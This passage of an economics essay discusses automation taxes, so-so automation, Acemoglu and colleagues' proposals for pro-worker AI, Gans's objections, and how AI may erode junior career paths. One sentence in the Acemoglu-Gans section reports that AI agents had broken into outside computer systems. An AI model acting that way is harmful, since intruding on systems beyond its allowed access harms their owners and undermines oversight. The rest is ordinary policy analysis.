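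Some studies find that the best robot tax is very low. Uwe Thuemmel, who also studied redistribution, put it at 1.8 percent for the United States if workers cannot change occupation and 0.86 percent if they can, with little effect on welfare in either case. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds a best rate of zero in its baseline, even though automation displaces unskilled workers there. It compares long-run outcomes, so it leaves out the transition, which is central to the analysis by Guerreiro and colleagues. These rates are not directly comparable with the 10 to 13 percent in the table above, because they apply to robots in general and not only to marginal tasks.

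Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, apply similar methods to AI. They find that a government should begin taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which may happen once AI can replace people in enough cognitive tasks. Their result depends on the incentive to keep doing cognitive work.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's "Inefficient Automation" starts from a failure in credit markets. Laid-off workers who cannot borrow against future earnings have to cut spending at once instead of spreading the loss over many years, and firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. This reason to slow automation would remain even if the tax code treated labor and capital perfectly, but it would weaken if displaced workers had better access to credit or income support.

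Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, attribute excessive automation to competition between firms. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces spending on its whole industry's products. In one of their illustrations, AI does a task for 30 that costs 100 with a worker. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage and would have spent half of the unrecovered wages on the industry's goods. The firm saves 70, and the industry loses 35 in sales. With ten equal competitors, the firm bears only 3.5 of that loss, so its net gain is 66.5, compared with 35 for the industry as a whole. Each further task is harder to automate, so firms continue until the added difficulty cancels their own gain, and they automate almost twice as much as they would if they acted together.

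A tax on profits doesn't help in this model. If the government takes 20 percent of profits, a firm keeps 80 percent of whatever it earns, so the choice that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable afterward. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task can remove the excess automation. In the example with ten firms, this tax would be 31.5 per task, which is the part of the lost sales that falls on competitors.

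The basic version of the model leaves out a good deal. Business owners spend nothing on the industry's goods and output stays fixed, so weaker demand lowers prices without reducing the amount people can buy. The authors count the lost profits and wages but not what customers gain from cheaper goods. They define the right amount of automation as the amount that would maximize the firms' combined profits, which is also what a cartel would want. They relax several of these assumptions in extensions and find that the problem persists. But their tax would fall on automation that saves 70 percent of the cost of labor, which Acemoglu and colleagues would leave alone or even subsidize.

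## Does the argument carry over to AI?

In the argument so far, firms choose among machines that already exist. But a few companies are still deciding what kind of AI to build. Acemoglu and colleagues address that decision in an extension to their 2020 paper on the tax code, and find that even a government with ideal taxes may have reason to steer research.

### From adopting machines to inventing them

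In the extension, developers offer firms a menu of technologies. A menu tilted toward automation lets firms automate more tasks but gives them fewer technologies that create new tasks for people. Developers start from the menu they inherited, and moving away from it in either direction costs more the further they go. Developers collect only a fixed fraction, κ, of what firms produce with their technology.

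Suppose research has gone too far toward automation, so that each step back toward new tasks would add 10 to the economy's output, and moving d steps costs d². Society gains the most from moving five steps, which maximizes 10d − d². A developer who collects a fifth of the output maximizes 2d − d² and moves only one step. Better taxes on labor and capital don't close this gap, because it comes from κ. The government would have to subsidize research on new tasks and discourage research on automation for a while. If it also set its taxes correctly, it could let firms choose which machines to install.

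In 2012, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and others reached a similar result about climate policy. If clean technologies start far behind dirty ones, a carbon tax is not enough, and the government should also subsidize clean research.

The result depends on the inherited technology. If it involved too little automation, developers would again move too little, and the government should subsidize automation research. Acemoglu and colleagues think US technology probably involves too much automation because taxes have favored machines for years, but they leave estimating the excess to future work. Their simulations attribute only a small part of the fall in the labor share to taxes, but leave out any effect on research. Climate policy has a firmer basis because economists can at least estimate the damage from a ton of carbon.

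### The claim about AI, from 2021 to 2026

Acemoglu applied the argument to AI in "AI's Future Doesn't Have to Be Dystopian", the lead essay in the 2021 *Boston Review* forum "Redesigning AI". He argued that the technology does not determine how it is used, and that schools and hospitals offered many chances to use it alongside workers. The economists Daniel Susskind and Erik Brynjolfsson were among those who responded.

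Susskind raised a basic objection to this hope in *A World Without Work* (2020). Machines that are capable enough could also take the new tasks, which economists tend to assume people will be best placed to do. Steering research toward new tasks would then help workers only for a time. Brynjolfsson's view is closer to Acemoglu's. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), he argued that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to use machines to imitate people instead of extending what people can do.

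In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson added the prediction that AI that merely replaces people is unlikely to do their work impressively better, because people have built up their skills over centuries. They also argued that much of what workers know is tacit and tied to its context, and that firms may lose this knowledge when they automate the work. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, quotes the main passage.

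Acemoglu and Johnson's reason to expect so-so automation from AI differs from the one in the 2020 model. In that model, automation is so-so at the last task a firm automates, however good its machines are. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on a prediction about how well AI will typically perform, which could be wrong.

Most of their evidence is historical. Electrification gave factories new work for engineers, managers and machine operators. Acemoglu and Johnson blame much of the later rise in inequality on choices made by companies and other powerful actors. This history is good evidence that technology can develop in more than one direction, but it can't be used to measure how far today's AI research is from the best direction.

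Acemoglu and Johnson describe the alternative with David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they sort technologies into five types.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
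| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automation | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
| New-task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics | Up | Up |
| Expertise-leveling | Device that lets a technician read blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Unclear |

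The three economists count only technology that creates new tasks as clearly pro-worker. They give examples of imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. A tool that let "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain a plane would lower mechanics' pay. An assistant that helped mechanics diagnose harder faults would make their training more useful, though it would also help novices compete with experienced colleagues. A program that taught mechanics to service spacecraft would give them expertise that hardly anyone has yet.

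"Pro-worker" is a different standard from "not excessive". A blood-oxygen reader, for example, may save far more than it costs and still lower the value of some people's skills. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker. A shortage of pro-worker AI is therefore not evidence of market failure.

### Fixing one distortion at a time

They then look for a market failure and suggest several besides the tax code. Firms may automate to avoid paying rents or to weaken a union. AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups build what those companies or their customers will buy. Many developers also pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

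The evidence for these claims is uneven. The 2020 paper measures the tax gap, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work estimates the cost of automating high-rent jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment for the claim that developers neglect pro-worker AI. They mention a less troubling explanation, that such tools may be harder to build or less profitable, but doubt that it fully accounts for the neglect.

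They propose taxing the hiring and training of workers at the same marginal rate as equipment and software. This is milder than the 2020 optimum, which taxed capital more heavily than labor. None of their nine policy proposals is an automation tax. That omission would make sense if Congress corrected the tax rates, because most of the case for an automation tax would then disappear. Firms would still be too eager to automate high-rent jobs, and developers might still need encouragement to create new tasks.

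If Congress left the tax rates alone, some of the other proposals could worsen excessive automation. Acemoglu and colleagues want tougher antitrust enforcement against dominant AI companies, partly to make room for different business models, but competition would also lower prices. As long as the tax code makes automation too cheap, an AI company's high markup acts as a crude automation tax, just as a higher bus fare offset the overpriced railway in Lancaster's example. Without the markup, firms would automate more marginal tasks. Cheaper AI would also spread tools that help workers, so the net effect could go either way.

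Some reforms would make others less necessary. Acemoglu and colleagues would relax licensing rules that keep nurse practitioners from doing work reserved for doctors. Where those rules create rents, relaxing them would also weaken the incentive for wasteful automation of doctors' work.

A developer determined to build AGI that outperforms people at everything will respond less to tax rates than one that cares only about profit, so the government would have to fund different research directly. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using grants, prizes and the government's buying power in health care and education. But companies may be pursuing AGI because they expect it to be profitable. In that case, that goal is not a separate distortion, and tax incentives should still work.

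The tax gap between labor and capital probably affects AI less than it affects robots. A firm usually pays for AI by subscription or by use and deducts the fee at once, as it does with wages. The firm owes no payroll tax on the fee, and the AI company can write off its servers immediately, which may lower the price of the service. But part of the fee pays the AI company's engineers, whose wages are taxed as labor, so the rates for equipment and software probably understate the total tax on an AI service.

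### Can anyone recognize pro-worker AI in advance?

Gans, who teaches at the University of Toronto, doubts that the argument carries over to AI. In his response to the 2026 proposal, he points out that expertise commands a high price because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people the same ability makes it less scarce, just as a school does. People who could read did very well when few others could, but nobody calls universal literacy anti-worker.

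The proposal's own examples support his doubts about prediction. Schneider Electric built an assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no wage data, and saving time on existing work is not the same as creating new work. They also compare an assistant for custodial workers with Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, though the assistant was meant to support workers' autonomy and the app was apparently meant to control them. The assistant could easily be turned into a tool for control too.

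Their clearest success is a chatbot that converts between speech and text for delivery workers in China with hearing impairments. These workers had received more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap and moved them ahead. This benefit was predictable because the tool removed a specific obstacle. A broad technology such as a language model has many uses, and a government would have to judge them one by one.

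Gans would start with whatever the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no obvious link to a bias against certain kinds of AI. That criticism is fair to the proposal to build AI expertise in government, but less fair to the tax proposal, which addresses a distortion that economists have measured.

He also thinks that people learn what AI does to jobs mainly by using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes his view that slowing AI therefore makes little sense unless its effects are irreversible. That exception matters here because a firm can cancel an AI subscription quickly but can't quickly replace experienced workers who have left the occupation. In the model of innovation, a research field that has gone in one direction for years is also expensive to redirect.

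Acemoglu and Gans returned to this disagreement in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Acemoglu wanted to keep AI within safe domains and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than a tool for everyone. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that such restrictions would discourage experiments and leave discovery to a few. Acemoglu also argued that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important. That argument does not depend on a market failure, since voters may accept lower output in exchange for better work, but the task model can't support it either.

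*The Economist* made a broader attack in August 2026, in an article titled "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, says it targeted Acemoglu's research on institutions and his work on AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, the article quoted an anonymous economist who accused him of building models to promote "previously tried and failed populist policies". Acemoglu said the article felt like a hit piece. The automation model's assumptions can be checked whatever his motives, and an accusation of populism doesn't show which of them is wrong. Alberto Garzón, who defended Acemoglu in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), made a more useful complaint, that his proposals are too vague.

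### Is today's AI so-so?

The case for slowing automation can fail where technical limits, rather than costs, keep firms from automating more. Acemoglu and colleagues concede this only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for AI, because automating the next task that becomes possible may bring a large saving.

AI keeps moving that technical limit. Suppose a new model makes it possible to automate five tasks, with savings of 60, 40, 20, 5 and 1 percent. Firms will use it for all five, and the last two uses are so-so. The automation tax of about 10 percent from the earlier simulation would stop only those two, while preventing the model's release would also give up the large savings. There can be a case for taxing the marginal uses of even a highly productive technology, but that case doesn't justify holding back the technology itself.

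In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), his best-known forecast, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. The total was low because he expected firms to find AI profitable in only about 5 percent of tasks, not because he expected tiny savings in each one. In those tasks he assumed average savings of 27 percent of labor costs, or about 14 percent of total costs. With savings of that size, automating would still be profitable under a 10 percent automation tax. It could still lower total wages if the stock of capital stayed fixed, as in the example at the start, so AI could hurt workers as a group without being excessive.

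Some evidence suggests larger savings. In his review of *Power and Progress*, Gans cited gains of up to 50 percent for programmers who used GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant. He also argued that reorganizing a firm around AI is so difficult that firms do it only when the gain is large. This counts against the prediction that AI automation will typically be mediocre. It weakens the argument about the marginal task less, because a firm that counts reorganization as a cost will still keep automating until the next task would bring no net saving.

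Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that Acemoglu ruled out widespread automation in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He, Autor and Johnson also judged AGI to be distant. They argued that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope is useful even though it can't diagnose anyone by itself. That argument has become weaker for programming, where AI agents now complete long projects with little supervision. It is stronger where mistakes are serious and hard to catch. AI may therefore be brilliant in one occupation and so-so in another, and this difference would not be visible in an average for the whole economy.

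Employment figures don't help much in judging whether AI is causing excessive automation. The New York Times' *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (2026) described the effect of AI on total employment as unclear. Even a clear rise wouldn't rule out excessive automation, since employment rose in the tax simulations when cheaper capital led firms to automate too much.

### Automating the first years of a career

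Young workers have a particular reason to worry about AI, because junior jobs also train people for senior ones. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) applies the idea of so-so technologies to this problem. In its model, people can either take a job that needs no experience or start a career in which they must do junior work before senior work.

Suppose a person on the career path earns 40 in the junior years and 60 in the senior years. A machine then does junior work for 38, so junior pay falls to match. Firms now use more of this cheaper work for each senior worker, which raises senior pay to about 62.1. Total career pay hardly changes, but more of it comes late. If income in the senior years is worth two-thirds as much as early income, the present value of the career falls from 80 to about 79.4. With interest rates unchanged, the machine would have to cost nearly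 40 percent less than the original junior wage for the career to be as attractive as before.

Some people therefore choose a job outside the career path, although they would have produced more over a lifetime on it. When the machine saves little, this lost production exceeds the saving and long-run output falls. Better machines can raise output even with fewer experienced workers.

Asriyan and colleagues prove that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy can help some people without hurting others, so this fall in output is not a market failure. Workers who are already senior gain from the machine because they get the higher senior pay and never had to accept the lower junior pay. Preventing the fall would hurt at least some workers, so a government would need a reason to put future generations first. Other research that Asriyan and colleagues cite does find a market failure,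 because firms and trainees can't easily make contracts that reflect the full value of learning on the job.

Their evidence comes from industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more jobs than others, their workforces aged, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In a version of the model fitted to the US economy, robots still raise total output, but so many people leave the labor force that growth in market output almost disappears. AI could have a similar effect on office careers if it takes over the work that beginners learn from. A tool that trained beginners faster would have the opposite effect, because they would spend fewer years on junior pay.
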